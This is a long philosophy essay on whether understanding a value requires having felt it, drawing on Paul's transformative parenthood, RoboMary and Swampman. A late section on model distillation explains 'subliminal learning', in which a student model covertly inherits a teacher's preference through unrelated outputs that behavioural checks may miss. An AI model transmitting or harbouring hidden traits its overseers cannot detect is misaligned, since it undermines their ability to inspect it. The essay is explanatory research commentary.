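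Friendship also isn't a feeling. Ruth may be delighted to see Ada in the morning and irritated with her by the evening. She will worry when Ada is ill and grieve if she dies. Ruth has already felt most of these emotions towards her parents so, unlike Irene, she may have no new feeling to discover. But she will be feeling them for the first time about someone she chose, who could have chosen somebody else. This makes it difficult to state specific experientialism about FRIENDSHIP in terms of emotions.

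A friendship is with one particular person. If Ruth wishes Ada well for Ada's sake, she won't be content to exchange her for someone equally witty and kind. Ruth knew from books that people don't treat friends as replaceable. A rationalist would say she also knew why, because she had read that friends share a history, which a replacement wouldn't have. An experientialist would answer that this explains why Ada is hard to replace, but that Ruth can't see why nobody else would do until she cares about Ada. Ruth could reply that she already feels this way about her mother.

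The philosopher P. F. Strawson, whom Benton also discusses, distinguished two attitudes towards other people. With an "objective" attitude, we treat someone as a case to study or manage. With a "participant" attitude, we are involved with them and may feel grateful to them or resent them. Ruth had to take something like the objective attitude towards the friendships she studied, as anyone does with strangers' friendships. But she grew up taking the participant attitude towards her parents, and that is probably why she can make sense of what she reads.

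Researchers could test this by asking children with and without close friends to explain why friends behave as they do in unfamiliar situations. But a difference between the groups would be hard to interpret, since some children may have no friends because they misunderstand what friends expect. It would be better to question the same children before and after they made their first close friend, and to compare them with children of the same age who still had none. Without this comparison, the researchers might mistake the effects of growing up for those of friendship.

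Stump's Mary would be a more extreme case than Ruth if she had no contact with other people before she met her mother. She couldn't use her parents as a model for friends, so she would have much more to learn from her first friend than Ruth would. But if Stump is right that infants need to know other people to learn a language, Mary would never have learned to read and could hardly have acquired her knowledge.

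## Becoming a parent: imagination and testimony in place of experience

Ruth could get to know Ada gradually and stop seeing her if she didn't enjoy her company, but a woman deciding whether to have a child can't try it out first. She will probably follow the advice in guides for prospective parents, and choose by thinking about what being a parent would be like for her. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that nobody can choose rationally in this way, because a person without children is in the same position as Mary before she sees red.

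Paul's argument is about how good parenthood would be for a particular person, not about whether she has a concept such as WORTHWHILE. But it raises a practical version of the same puzzle. Can someone who has never had a child find out how good it is to be a parent, or why it is good? She could try to imagine it or ask people who have children.

### The numbers Paul says are missing

According to decision theory, the standard account of rational choice, the rational option is the one with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

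Suppose Nora has no children and rates her present life at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. She thinks that if she had a child, there would be an 80% chance of the early years going smoothly and a 20% chance of their being very hard. If smooth years would be worth 90 to her and hard years 20, the calculation is:

- Remaining childless: 1 × 60 = 60
- Having a child: (0.8 × 90) + (0.2 × 20) = 76

She should therefore have a child. But if smooth years would be worth only 65 to her and hard years 10, having a child has an expected value of (0.8 × 65) + (0.2 × 10) = 54, and she should stay as she is.

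Paul objects to the 90 and the 20, not to the probabilities, which Nora can estimate from what happens to other people. The 90 and the 20 are supposed to measure what it would be like for Nora to have her own child, including all the emotions and desires that would follow. Nora doesn't know what that would be like, so according to Paul she can't put even a rough value on it. All she can write is (0.8 × ?) + (0.2 × ?). She might guess a number that turns out to be right, but that wouldn't make her choice rational. Deciding against a child because of how parenthood would feel is no more rational, since it relies on the same missing values.

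Nora could try to decide on other grounds, such as the cost of raising a child. Paul replies that the experience of having the child might turn out to be so good or bad that it outweighs everything else.

Decision theorists also have rules for choosing under ignorance, when a person doesn't know how likely the outcomes are. A cautious person can pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and an optimist can pick the one with the best possible outcome. The first rule might favour the plain steak in an unfamiliar restaurant, and the second the unusual seafood. Both rules still require the person to know how good or bad each outcome would be, and a diner can judge this only because she has eaten steak and seafood before.

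Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that people can estimate the missing values. A new experience usually resembles some familiar ones, so a person can partly know what it would be like and judge how likely she is to find it desirable. If Nora considers the two sets of values above equally likely, the expected value of having a child is 65, halfway between 76 and 54, and she should have one. Sharadin (2015) similarly argues that reasonable expectations are enough for a rational choice.

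Paul considers a version of this idea using Vegemite, an Australian spread that some people love and others find disgusting. Someone who has never tasted it could list "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" as separate outcomes. Paul answers that this person couldn't give either outcome a value because they wouldn't know how intense the delight or disgust would be. This seems too strict. The person has eaten other delicious and disgusting things, so they have good reason to think that a bad mouthful of Vegemite would be worse than dry toast and better than food poisoning. To defend her conclusion, Paul needs to show that no estimate of the value of parenthood is more reasonable than any other, and that doesn't follow from Nora's not knowing exactly what parenthood is like.

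### New knowledge and new priorities

Paul calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if it teaches a person something that she could, in practice, learn only by having it. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is an example. An experience is "personally transformative" if it also changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing her most basic preferences. Tasting Vegemite rarely does this, but Paul thinks that having a first child is transformative in both ways for most people.

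Paul attributes the change partly to pregnancy, birth and hormones, and partly to seeing and touching one's own newborn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a parent's goals as reorganising around the child, but adds that the same can happen with an adopted child, or even a dog or cat. If so, the change doesn't require giving birth and may have more to do with being responsible for someone who depends on you.

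The two kinds of transformation cause different problems for Nora. The first is that she doesn't know what her Saturdays with a child would be like. Suppose a perfect film of the future let her feel exactly what they would involve. She might be dismayed by the mess and the early start, and give them a value of 20. But the parent she would become might care much less about sleep and give them 80. Paul mentions evidence that people's preferences do sometimes change in this way. Even after the film, Nora would not know which number to use.

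In terms of the five abilities, an epistemically transformative experience teaches a person what something is like, while a personally transformative one can change which values motivate her. Someone could know how parents feel without sharing their priorities.

### Imagining grief and parenthood

Blaiklock thinks "dramatic imagination" can stand in for a missing emotion. This involves taking up a perspective different from one's own and imagining what it might be like to value things in a new way. If Nora pictures herself, as she is now, being woken at 4 a.m. by a crying baby, she will probably imagine being annoyed. To imagine the scene dramatically, she would have to picture it as it would seem to someone who loves the baby and is worried about why it is crying.

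Blaiklock's main example is the concept GRIEVOUS. He argues that someone who has never grieved can come to understand it by imagining the loss of a loved one. Consider a young man, Tom, whose family and friends are all alive. He missed his sister badly when she moved abroad, and once lay awake while his father was in surgery. He can use these memories to imagine that his sister has died, that he keeps thinking of things to tell her, and that nobody else remembers their childhood holidays. Blaiklock points out that a value concept often goes with a range of emotions. Tom has already felt several that go with GRIEVOUS, including fear for someone he loves and longing for someone who is away.

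Tom already values his sister, so imagining her gone seems to show him why grief is a fitting response to a death. He may still underestimate how exhausting grief is or how long it lasts. This fits Blaiklock's general experientialism, since Tom relies on emotions he has felt to understand one he hasn't.

Blaiklock considers the objection that some experiences are too unlike anything in a person's past for her to imagine them, but he doesn't think this rules out the kind of imagining he describes. Paul accepts that people can often imagine new experiences, and explains in an article from the John Templeton Foundation that we can know some new things because we already have the ingredients. The article gives the example of an avocado milkshake, which anyone who has tasted avocados and milkshakes can imagine. Mary can't imagine red this way, because no combination of black, white and grey produces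 it. Paul thinks parenthood is like red in this respect, whereas Tom's imagined grief is more like the milkshake.

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, replies that Paul is wrong about parenthood. Before Harman had a child, she had sometimes felt like a parent towards a sister seven years younger. She had also watched a close friend raise a baby and had come to love the baby herself. When her own child was born, there was no great revelation, and loving the child felt much as she had imagined. Harman adds that although a woman can't know in advance whether she will have an easy baby or postpartum depression, she may know a good deal about what each would be like, especially if she has been depressed before.

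Paul had anticipated part of this reply. She thinks looking after other people's children teaches someone how to hold a bottle, but not what it is like to create and raise a child of her own. Harman also concedes that parenthood brought a kind of joy she had never felt before, though she says she knew it would. Paul could reply that someone can know a new joy is coming without knowing what it is like, just as Mary could know in her room that she would enjoy seeing red without knowing what that is like. And a parent who remembers having imagined it all correctly may be remembering her expectations differently because of what happened later.

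The novelist Zadie Smith, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, describes life with her child as a "strange admixture of terror, pain, and delight" that she came to recognise as joy. Smith seems to have learned something about joy by becoming a parent, which supports Paul. But she explains it by naming three feelings that people without children have also had. A reader who has felt all three can begin to imagine the mixture, though perhaps not its strength. So Nora seems better placed than Mary, but worse placed than someone imagining a milkshake.

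### Asking people who have children

Harman's second reply is that Nora could choose rationally even if parenthood were completely unimaginable. Suppose many people have opened a mysterious box. They all report an amazing experience, unlike anything they had expected, and their lives seem to have gone better since. You have no idea what the experience is like, but you have good evidence that it is worth having, so it would be rational to open the box. If everyone who opened a different box said the experience was horrible and seemed less happy afterwards, it would be rational to leave that one shut.

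Similarly, friends with children and older friends without them could tell Nora what they have gained and lost. She can use their reports to fill in the missing value in her calculation without knowing what the experience feels like.

Paul agrees that people can choose on the basis of how parenthood has turned out for others, but she sees two difficulties. First, the evidence she had in 2015 didn't favour having children. An analysis of survey data had found no group of parents who reported better emotional well-being than people without children, although another study had found that fathers were more satisfied with their lives. Second, choosing this way seems to require people to ignore their own feelings. Paul imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one purely because of the statistics. If the statistics had favoured having children,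 the same reasoning would have required Anne, who has always thought a child would make her miserable, to have one.

Paul's second difficulty is less serious if Nora can ask people like her. She might talk to parents who were also devoted to their work and hated being woken early, and give their answers more weight. Paul doubts that anyone knows which characteristics matter. Harman thinks a trusted adviser who did know could give Nora a good basis for her decision. Harman also questions what the surveys measure, because parenthood may make a life more meaningful even if it makes ordinary days less happy.

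Harman gives a different reason for caution. A fourteen-year-old might reason that if she has a baby now, she will love it and be glad she had it, so she should have one. This is bad reasoning, although "if I study tonight, I'll be glad tomorrow" is good reasoning. The student cares about passing the exam both now and tomorrow, whereas the girl would be glad only because of her attachment to a particular child, which she can't have before the child exists. A mother can reasonably be glad that her son exists while believing that her life would have gone better if she had waited.

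Parents who tell Nora that having children was the best thing they ever did may therefore be expressing love for their children rather than comparing two possible lives. Harman proposes asking them why they think so. If a parent says only that she can't imagine life without her daughter, Nora has learned little about whether to have a child herself. The parent's judgement is better evidence if she can say what she gave up and what she got in return.

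### A stranger's rating of a date

Psychologists have compared people's own forecasts with other people's reports, though not about anything as important as parenthood. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues did this in two experiments with undergraduates in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009). Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009) describes both.

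In the first experiment, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a male student. Some saw his photograph and a short profile with details such as his height, home town and favourite film. Others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of her own date with him. After the date, each woman rated how much she had enjoyed it, and the researchers measured her error as the gap between her prediction and this rating. Errors were 49% smaller for the women who had seen only the other woman's rating. Yet 84% of the participants thought that a photograph and profile would help them more in predicting how much they would enjoy a date with a different man. The experiment was small, with 33 women according to Time and 25 according to the paper's abstract.

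In the second experiment, 88 participants each wrote a story, which another student would supposedly use to classify the writer's personality as one of three types. The participants predicted how they would feel if they got the least flattering result. Some had read descriptions of the types, while others had read only how one other student had reacted to that result. The second group's prediction errors were 63% smaller.

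These results support Harman's view that a person can learn how good an experience will be for her without learning much about what it will be like. But the students were forecasting mild and familiar feelings, and a five-minute date doesn't change anyone's priorities. Gilbert told Time that the method works best when the other person is similar to you. He suggested that only a previous spouse could really help someone predict how a marriage would go, then immediately doubted it because he was a different person with his second wife. Parenthood could cause a similar problem, since the people giving advice have already changed.

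The experiments also gave the women little opportunity to use their imagination. Knowing a man's height and favourite film is not much help in imagining a conversation with him, and nobody asked the women to take up a different perspective, as Blaiklock recommends. Still, other research suggests that people are poor forecasters even when they know a good deal. *Prosocial spending encourages happiness* describes studies in which people predicted how they would feel after getting a test grade or having a five-minute conversation, and their predictions often proved quite inaccurate minutes later. Students have had many grades and conversations, so lack of experience can't explain their errors. Having felt something before doesn't guarantee that a person will predict it accurately.

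### Knowing that something is good and seeing why

A woman who sees that a stranger rated a date with a man at 72 may predict well how much she will enjoy her own date with him. But she won't know why she is likely to enjoy it, because the rating doesn't show whether he is funny, kind or a good listener.

Moral philosophers draw a similar distinction. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013), a survey of the debate, discusses the idea that people should try to gain "moral understanding" and use it to judge moral questions for themselves, instead of trusting what others tell them. Suppose a wise friend tells Nora that it would be wrong to have a child just to save her marriage. If the friend is reliable, Nora may now know that it would be wrong. But if she doesn't see why, she won't be able to say whether it would also be wrong to have a second child as company for the first. On Hills's view, testimony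 can give Nora the knowledge but not the understanding. *Communicating your point of view* (Faulkner, 2021) describes this as a popular argument against relying on moral testimony.

One reply, defended by Sliwa (2012), is that moral testimony is no different from any other kind. When an engineer tells you that a bridge is unsafe, you don't come to understand bridges, but you would be foolish to ignore her. The blog post *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives only knowledge, not understanding, but denies that this makes it harmful. Someone who doesn't know a moral truth doesn't understand it either, so she loses nothing by being told it and can still work out why it is true.

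Neither reply undermines Hills's distinction, but a friend can give Nora reasons as well as a verdict. She might say that a child shouldn't have to keep two adults together, and that it would sense the strain long before it could understand it. Nora could then use these reasons to judge the case of the second child for herself. Hills could fairly say that Nora still had to understand the reasons herself. But if Nora can do this easily once she has heard them, testimony has given her most of what she needed to understand.

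Reasons are harder to pass on when they depend on what an experience is like. *Mother Knows Best* argues that being pregnant can provide knowledge crucial for understanding the ethics of abortion, and that this knowledge is very difficult to convey to people who have never been pregnant. They may have to rely partly on testimony. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, describes David Borman's argument that when someone says "that's demeaning to me", others should accept it, because each of us is best placed to understand our own experiences. Those others might then know that a remark is demeaning and avoid making it, without fully understanding what is wrong with it.

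People do communicate a good deal about their experiences. Faulkner's example is a colleague who rolls her eyes in a meeting to show how dull she finds it. This works easily because the person who sees her is bored too. Karl Marlantes wrote a book about what it is like to go to war, presumably hoping to reach some readers who had never been in one. For these readers, description and imagination depend on each other, because his descriptions give them something to imagine, and they have to draw on fear and exhaustion they remember from elsewhere to make sense of it.

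Reports from people like Nora, used alone, are probably her best guide to how good parenthood would be for her, even if they contain only ratings. Imagination alone is a less accurate guide to that, but it is better for understanding why parenthood might be good, because it lets her consider a child as a loving parent would. She could understand why parents put up with broken nights and still be wrong about whether she would be happy as a parent.

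If Nora listens to parents and imagines their lives well, a specific experientialist can still say she doesn't know exactly how it feels to love her own child. She also isn't yet moved by that love, since the child doesn't exist. But it is hard to find anything else about the value of parenthood that she must have missed.

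## Copying a learned feeling from one agent to another

Parents can describe to Nora how they love their children, but they can't give her that love. Suppose a surgeon could. Nora, who has never looked after a child, wakes up ready to be alarmed by a cough in the night and delighted by a first word. She now has a parent's affective pattern, meaning a learned disposition to respond to something as good or bad, whether or not the response is felt. But she lacks the history that normally produces it. Does she understand what is good about being a parent, or does she only imitate people who do?

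Philosophers have asked a similar question about colour, using characters who have never seen red but end up in the state that seeing it leaves behind.

### RoboMary

In *Sweet Dreams*, Dennett turns Jackson's colour scientist into a robot. RoboMary is a standard Mark 19, except that her cameras are black and white. While she waits for colour cameras, she learns everything about how Mark 19s see colour, including the number that stands for each shade. She then writes a program that looks up the usual colour of whatever is in front of her and adds the right numbers to the image, so that a ripe banana registers as yellow. To check her work, she compares her numbers with those inside other Mark 19s looking at the same things. When her colour cameras arrive and she switches the program off, she notices no difference and has to check that the new cameras are in place.

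An obvious objection is that RoboMary cheated by giving herself colour experiences early, so Dennett describes a second version in which a lock on her colour system limits it to shades of grey, even when she imagines things. Locked RoboMary builds a model of herself without the lock. She looks at a tomato, which appears grey to her, and records the thousands of effects this has on the rest of her system (state A). She then works out what state the model would be in if it saw the same tomato in red (state B). Finally, she notes every difference between the two states and adjusts herself until she is in state B.

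State B is the state that an experience of red would normally have caused in her. It isn't itself an experience of red, or even an imagined one. Dennett concludes that she now knows what it is like to see a red tomato, and that colour cameras will not surprise her.

Some readers will reply that robots don't have experiences, so the story has nothing to do with Mary. Dennett thinks they are assuming that materialism is false, which is the conclusion they were supposed to argue for.

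### Whether she worked it out

In *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience*, Alter accepts that RoboMary ends up knowing what red is like but denies that she deduced it. Deducing something, in the relevant sense, means working it out by reason alone from what one already knows. Alter compares two ways of learning that the angles of a trapezoid add up to 360 degrees. You might prove it from Euclid's axioms, or a future neuroscientist might give you a device that puts your brain into the state of someone who knows the answer, but that works only if you first think about the axioms for a few seconds. Both methods use the axioms, but only the proof is a deduction.

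RoboMary's method is more like the device. She uses her scientific knowledge to find out which state to be in and then puts herself into it. Alter thinks any similar story faces a dilemma. If the state contains information about how red looks, she has given herself the answer instead of working it out. If it doesn't, it is hard to see how she could learn how red looks by being in it.

Dennett replied that this relies on an "improbable and extravagant distinction" between pure deduction and other intelligent ways of finding things out. He had already noticed a related difficulty with a human Mary who daydreams until she hits on what red looks like, and then picks out a red circle from three coloured ones. One reader will say that she figured it out without experience, while another will say that imagining red was itself an experience of red, so she proves Jackson's point. Dennett says that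 if nothing can count as knowing what red is like without also counting as experiencing it, the whole debate has been about a definition.

In *What RoboDennett still doesn't know*, Beaton (2005) locates the mistake elsewhere, because he thinks the argument depends on whether Dennett is right that there is no fact of the matter about what subjective experience consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone with no visual system could presumably learn the physical facts about colour and still be unable to imagine blue. In that case, the ability to imagine blue isn't part of the knowledge, even if Mary could use that knowledge to gain the ability.

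Alter seems right that RoboMary doesn't refute Jackson, whose argument is about what one can deduce from physical facts. But experientialists about value claim that understanding a value requires having felt it. Alter's objection doesn't help them, because he agrees that RoboMary can know what red is like without having seen it.

### Swamp Mary

Dennett gets Mary to the same state more quickly in his Swamp Mary example, an idea he credits to Gabriel Love. Just before Mary leaves her room, lightning happens to rearrange her brain into the state it would be in if she had seen a red rose. It gives her only the abilities, and perhaps the false memories, that seeing one would have left behind, without making her hallucinate a rose. When she is shown her first real rose, she reacts as if it were her second.

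Alter calls knowledge like hers "unearned". He sees no good reason to deny that she has it, since she is in much the same state as anyone who has seen red but isn't looking at it or picturing it now. Peter Unger had described a similar case in 1966, in which scientists build a cell-for-cell duplicate of someone who knows what red looks like. Jackson later agreed that it was a mistake to say nobody could know what red or pain is like without having experienced it. He wrote that people remember these things through traces in the brain, and that "false 'memory' traces are enough".

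This is awkward for Zagzebski, who holds that a person without a memory trace of an emotion can't understand judgements based on it. If the trace is what matters, a surgeon could supply it, and the scholar who has never felt shame could wake up knowing how it feels. Experientialists could respond by requiring only the state that an emotion normally leaves behind. This is a sensible retreat and makes little difference in practice, since nobody can yet create such a state in a person except by causing the emotion. But it means that the experience matters only because it produces that state.

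The surgeon could copy shame from one brain to another with complete accuracy without understanding it or ever finding out how it feels. Alter imagines a similar case, in which the original Mary studies a recipient of unearned knowledge through her black-and-white monitors. She could describe every change in the recipient's brain and still not know whether the recipient had learned what red looks like or what green looks like.

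A copy might also succeed without any visible sign. Alter describes John, who has seen red but can't imagine or recognise it for a while after a brain injury. When he recovers, he can recognise red but not green, although he has seen nothing red in the meantime. Alter infers that John had the knowledge all along, and compares it to the fragility of a glass cup, which remains fragile when packing material protects it. So if Nora showed no sign of a parent's feelings after her operation, we couldn't immediately conclude that the operation had failed.

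### Swampman and the missing past

Swamp Mary is named after Swampman, a more drastic case from Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind*. Davidson imagines that lightning destroys his body while he is standing in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends in English and seems to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference.

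Davidson still thought there was a difference. He argued that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends because he has never met them. Swampman makes the sound "house", but he didn't learn it in a setting that would give it a meaning. Davidson couldn't see how Swampman could mean anything by his words or have any thoughts.

This draws on Hilary Putnam's argument about a planet where a different liquid looks and behaves just like water. Someone there who is physically identical to a person on Earth refers to the other liquid when she says "water", because she learned the word from that liquid. If so, what people mean depends partly on their past dealings with things, not only on the present state of their brains. Davidson extended this to beliefs and other thoughts, but he added in a footnote that an artificial creature could think and that Swampman simply needs time to acquire a history.

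Millikan, in *On Swampkinds*, argues that Swampman lacks both a personal and an evolutionary history. Her view is a teleological theory, on which what a mental state is about depends at least partly on functions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). Millikan thinks that organs have their functions because of how they evolved. Swampman has no ancestors, so nothing in his head is *for* forming beliefs or avoiding contradictions, and nothing determines whether he is using his brain correctly. She concludes that he doesn't think at all, truly or falsely.

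If Millikan is right, Swampman can't be wrong to fear a friendly dog, since there is nothing his fear is supposed to do, and the idea of a fitting emotion wouldn't apply to him. Nora, by contrast, has ordinary ancestors and learned about babies, coughs and illness in the ordinary way. Only one part of her mind lacks its usual history, so even someone who fully accepts Davidson's and Millikan's views could allow that her new alarm is about a child's health.

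Many philosophers find the verdict on Swampman too hard to believe. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which Swampman was the main reason the author's colleagues gave for rejecting theories like Millikan's. If you asked him whether he should change careers, he would weigh the job market and give a thoughtful answer, which looks very much like thinking.

Millikan replies that resembling people isn't enough to bring Swampman under a science of human psychology. Scientists can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one frog because frogs are alike for a reason, their shared ancestry. Swampman resembles other people only because he resembles Davidson, and he resembles Davidson by accident.

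Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, agrees that Swampman can't serve as an example of a thinking creature, but suggests using him to remove history from an explanation and see whether the explanation still works. Researchers sometimes remove part of an animal's brain for a similar reason. If the animal can still do a task just as well, that part probably wasn't contributing.

A copied fear often explains behavior and fits the danger as well as the original does. A frightened man steps back from thin ice because of what he notices and how he is disposed to react, so a duplicate of him would step back too. The ice is just as dangerous to the duplicate, so his fear seems as fitting as the original's.

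Gratitude is different. Suppose a friend once lent Davidson money when he badly needed it. Swampman would feel grateful to her, but she has never done anything for him. If he learned his origin, he would have to admit that the debt was Davidson's. The same is true of much of friendship. A surgeon could give Ruth, who has never had a friend, all of somebody's affection for Ada. Ruth might then know what it is like to care about a friend, but Ada would still be a stranger who had never wished her well. A missing past therefore matters more for understanding LOYAL or FRIENDSHIP than for understanding DANGEROUS, because a person has to know whose past justifies the feeling.

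### Three tests

A perfect duplicate would do whatever the original would do, so no test of behaviour could tell them apart. A surgeon who transfers a single feeling leaves most of the donor's mind behind, and then it makes sense to ask what is missing. We can ask three things about a copied pattern:

- **Extension.** Does it extend sensibly to new situations?
- **Revision.** Does it change when the reasons for it fail?
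- **Connection.** Does it connect to the agent's other concerns?

These roughly match three of the five abilities. Extension means applying a concept correctly, revision shows whether someone sees why a response is fitting, and connection is relevant to whether the value moves them.

Suppose the calm mountaineer once heard a hollow thump under the snow just before a slope gave way. She has been wary of that sound ever since, because it can mean that a weak layer has collapsed. A surgeon copies her wariness into Leo, who has always lived in a hot, flat city and knows nothing about snow. On his first mountain holiday, Leo hears a thump and stops dead. His copied fear extends very well to new situations. He also stops on other slopes, including some the mountaineer has never seen, and when the sound is fainter or further away.

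Then a guide digs down and finds that one of these thumps came from the lid of a buried water tank. The mountaineer relaxes at once, because the sound worried her only as a sign of a weak layer. Leo has copied her response without understanding why it is fitting. He doesn't know that the sound was a sign of anything, so the guide's discovery gives him no reason to relax, and he is as frightened of the tank as of an avalanche.

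He does better on connection, but only partly. He wants to live, and his fear makes him turn back. But he can't weigh the risk against his wish to reach the hut before dark, because he doesn't know what he is risking. The mountaineer could decide that a small slope above a flat meadow was worth crossing.

If the surgeon gave the same fear to Irene, who knew all about the dangers of ice before she was ever afraid, she would understand the guide's discovery immediately. Leo fails because he lacks the theoretical understanding that the mountaineer gained along with her fear, not because he never heard the original thump, since Irene never heard it either. If someone explained weak layers to him that evening, he could probably pass the next day.

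RoboMary and Swamp Mary are more like Irene than Leo. Both already know every scientific fact about colour, so their stories make copying look more impressive than it would be for a recipient who knew nothing.

Revising a feeling is a demanding test, and people often fail it even with feelings they acquired in the normal way. Someone with a phobia may know that a spider is harmless and still be terrified of it. Her understanding depends on whether she can see that her fear no longer fits, even if she still feels it, and Leo can't see this about his own feeling.

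### Fear without the original injury

People can acquire fears from one another. In 2004, Olsson and Phelps compared fear learned from electric shocks with fear learned by watching someone else or by instruction. The people who received no shocks acquired their fear from someone else's experience or from a warning, without the personal history that normally teaches someone to fear a thing.

Instruction has an advantage over Leo's surgery because a warning usually includes the reason for the fear. A person who fears a signal because she was told a shock will follow knows that her fear would be pointless if, for example, someone unplugged the machine. Watching someone else's reaction provides less information. A child who sees her father flinch from a dog may not know whether he minded its size, its bark or that it was loose. She may come to fear every dog she meets and be unable to say what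 a safe dog would be like. She would then be in Leo's position, although her father could easily explain his reaction.

In 2019, Vetere and colleagues came closer to Swamp Mary's lightning by stimulating mice's brains directly to create a memory of an odour that had no original event behind it. If such a memory makes a mouse avoid the real odour, it has extended from a pattern of stimulation to an actual smell. But the odour never came with anything bad, so there was never a reason to avoid it that could later stop applying. The mouse might lose its aversion after meeting the odour many times without harm, as an ordinarily trained mouse might, and neither would need to understand why staying away had once made sense. The failure on revision therefore has more to do with being a mouse than with having an artificial memory.

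In 2018, Bédécarrats and colleagues reported passing sensitisation from one sea slug to another by transferring RNA, a molecule that cells use to carry and regulate genetic instructions. A sensitised animal reacts more strongly than usual after being harmed. If the result is right, the second slug received a lasting effect of the first slug's injury without being injured.

It is doubtful that the experiment transferred a memory. Sensitisation makes an animal jumpier in general, and it needn't involve any record of what happened. The RNA might have made the second slug's nerve cells more excitable, as a drug could. Many neuroscientists also think that animals store memories mainly in the connections between particular nerve cells, and it isn't clear how injected RNA could rebuild those. General jumpiness isn't about anything, so it doesn't rest on a reason that could fail to hold or involve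 a value the slug could misunderstand. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about copying a fear of something.

### Language models that learn from other models

Engineers routinely copy dispositions between AI models. In distillation, they train one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 70% and another 20%, training adjusts the student's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until its probabilities are similar. The student can come to share the teacher's preferences without training on the material that produced them. These preferences count as affective patterns if the model treats some things as better than others, whether or not it feels anything.

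In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs can pick up one of the teacher's preferences even when those outputs are unrelated to it, if the two share a starting model. For example, a teacher that favours owls might pass on that preference through lists of numbers.

A toy model with two weights, u and v, both starting at 0, shows how this can happen. The model's liking for owls is 2u + v, and its output when asked for a number is u + 3v. Training the teacher to like owls changes u to 0.2 and v to 0.1. This raises its liking for owls from 0 to 0.5, but it also raises its number output by the same amount, because both depend on the same weights.

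The student starts with both weights at 0 and trains only on the number. The most direct way to raise u + 3v to 0.5 is to change v three times as much as u, which gives u = 0.05 and v = 0.15. The student's liking for owls is now 2 × 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.25, half of the teacher's, although it never trained on anything about owls.

The general argument has the same shape. Let *a* be the small change in the teacher's weights that strengthens its preference most directly.

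1. On an unrelated prompt, the teacher's output moves by about J*a*, where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly.
2. One small step of training the student to match this output changes its weights by *s* = ηJᵀJ*a*, where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.
3. The overlap between the two changes is *a* · *s* = η‖J*a*‖². This is a positive number times a square, so it can't be negative.

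The student's weights therefore move partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, their movement has no overlap with it. Since *a* is the direction that strengthens the preference, any positive overlap with *a* strengthens the preference in the student too.

The argument needs the shared starting point so that the same J appears in both of the first two steps. If the student's weights had different effects, the overlap would no longer be a square and could be negative. In the toy example, a student whose liking for owls was 2u − v would learn the same number and end up at −0.05, liking owls slightly less than before. The argument also covers only small changes, and it doesn't guarantee that a preference will survive long training or be strong enough to notice. If J*a* is zero, the unrelated outputs carry no trace of the preference, so the student learns nothing about it.

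A preference for owls has no obvious reasons behind it, so a more useful case for the three tests is a teacher that has learned to favour a supplier because the supplier is honest. Suppose a student picks up this preference from lists of numbers. It may recommend the supplier for paper, for furniture, and in a conversation about charities that need office equipment. None of these situations appeared in its training data, so the preference would have extended to new cases.

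If the supplier is then caught falsifying its invoices, a teacher whose preference depended on honesty should drop it. But the student may keep recommending it, because the preference may have been copied without its link to honesty. The student could condemn false invoices in one answer and recommend the supplier in the next, which would also be a failure of connection. However, the link is stored in the teacher's weights too, so some of it might pass to the student in the same hidden way. Engineers who tested only whether the student favoured the same suppliers as its teacher couldn't tell whether the link had passed.

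Distillation can do better if the teacher's outputs include its reasons. A student trained on "choose this supplier, because its accounts are honest" is at least given the connection, as Leo would be if someone told him about weak layers. Engineers would still have to check that the student uses the reason rather than just repeating it. They could change only the facts about the supplier's honesty and see whether the recommendation changes.

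## Language models that learn about feelings from text

A student model can pick up a teacher model's preferences, but the first teacher models learned mainly from people's writing. Developers train a language model to predict the next word of a passage, adjusting its weights to make the actual next word more probable. To predict sentences like a widow's remark that she still lays the table for two, a model has to pick up patterns in what bereaved people do and remember. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so it also helps a model to represent what the writer is feeling. Developers then train the model further on people's judgements of its answers. A model therefore learns to use "grief" and "friend" from people who have grieved and had friends.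 Ruth learned about friendship in much the same way, though she had already loved her parents.

### Rating words and listing associations

Psychologists have asked people to rate thousands of words on qualities such as how pleasant a thing is or how strongly they experience it through touch. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people's concepts with those of models including GPT-4. It concludes that a model may be able to learn about emotion from language alone, but that its knowledge of sensation and movement will be "impoverished". Xu and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. Models' ratings were close to people's for features that don't involve the senses or the body, but less close for sensory and motor features.

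Models did well on emotion, which is surprising if understanding emotion words requires having felt the emotions. One possible reason is that people often write about whether things are pleasant or frightening, but seldom mention which muscles they use to handle them. The pattern isn't settled, however. In a 2025 study of nine models, Wang and colleagues found gaps for emotional and social features too.

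*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one task, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 features, such as colour, emotion and morality. In two other experiments, the models listed whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", and the researchers sorted the answers into categories. The table gives the best model's correlation with people's responses, and an estimate of how well two groups of people would agree with each other.

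| Task | Best model with people | People with people |
|---|---|---|
| Rating nouns on 14 features | 0.76 | 0.89 |
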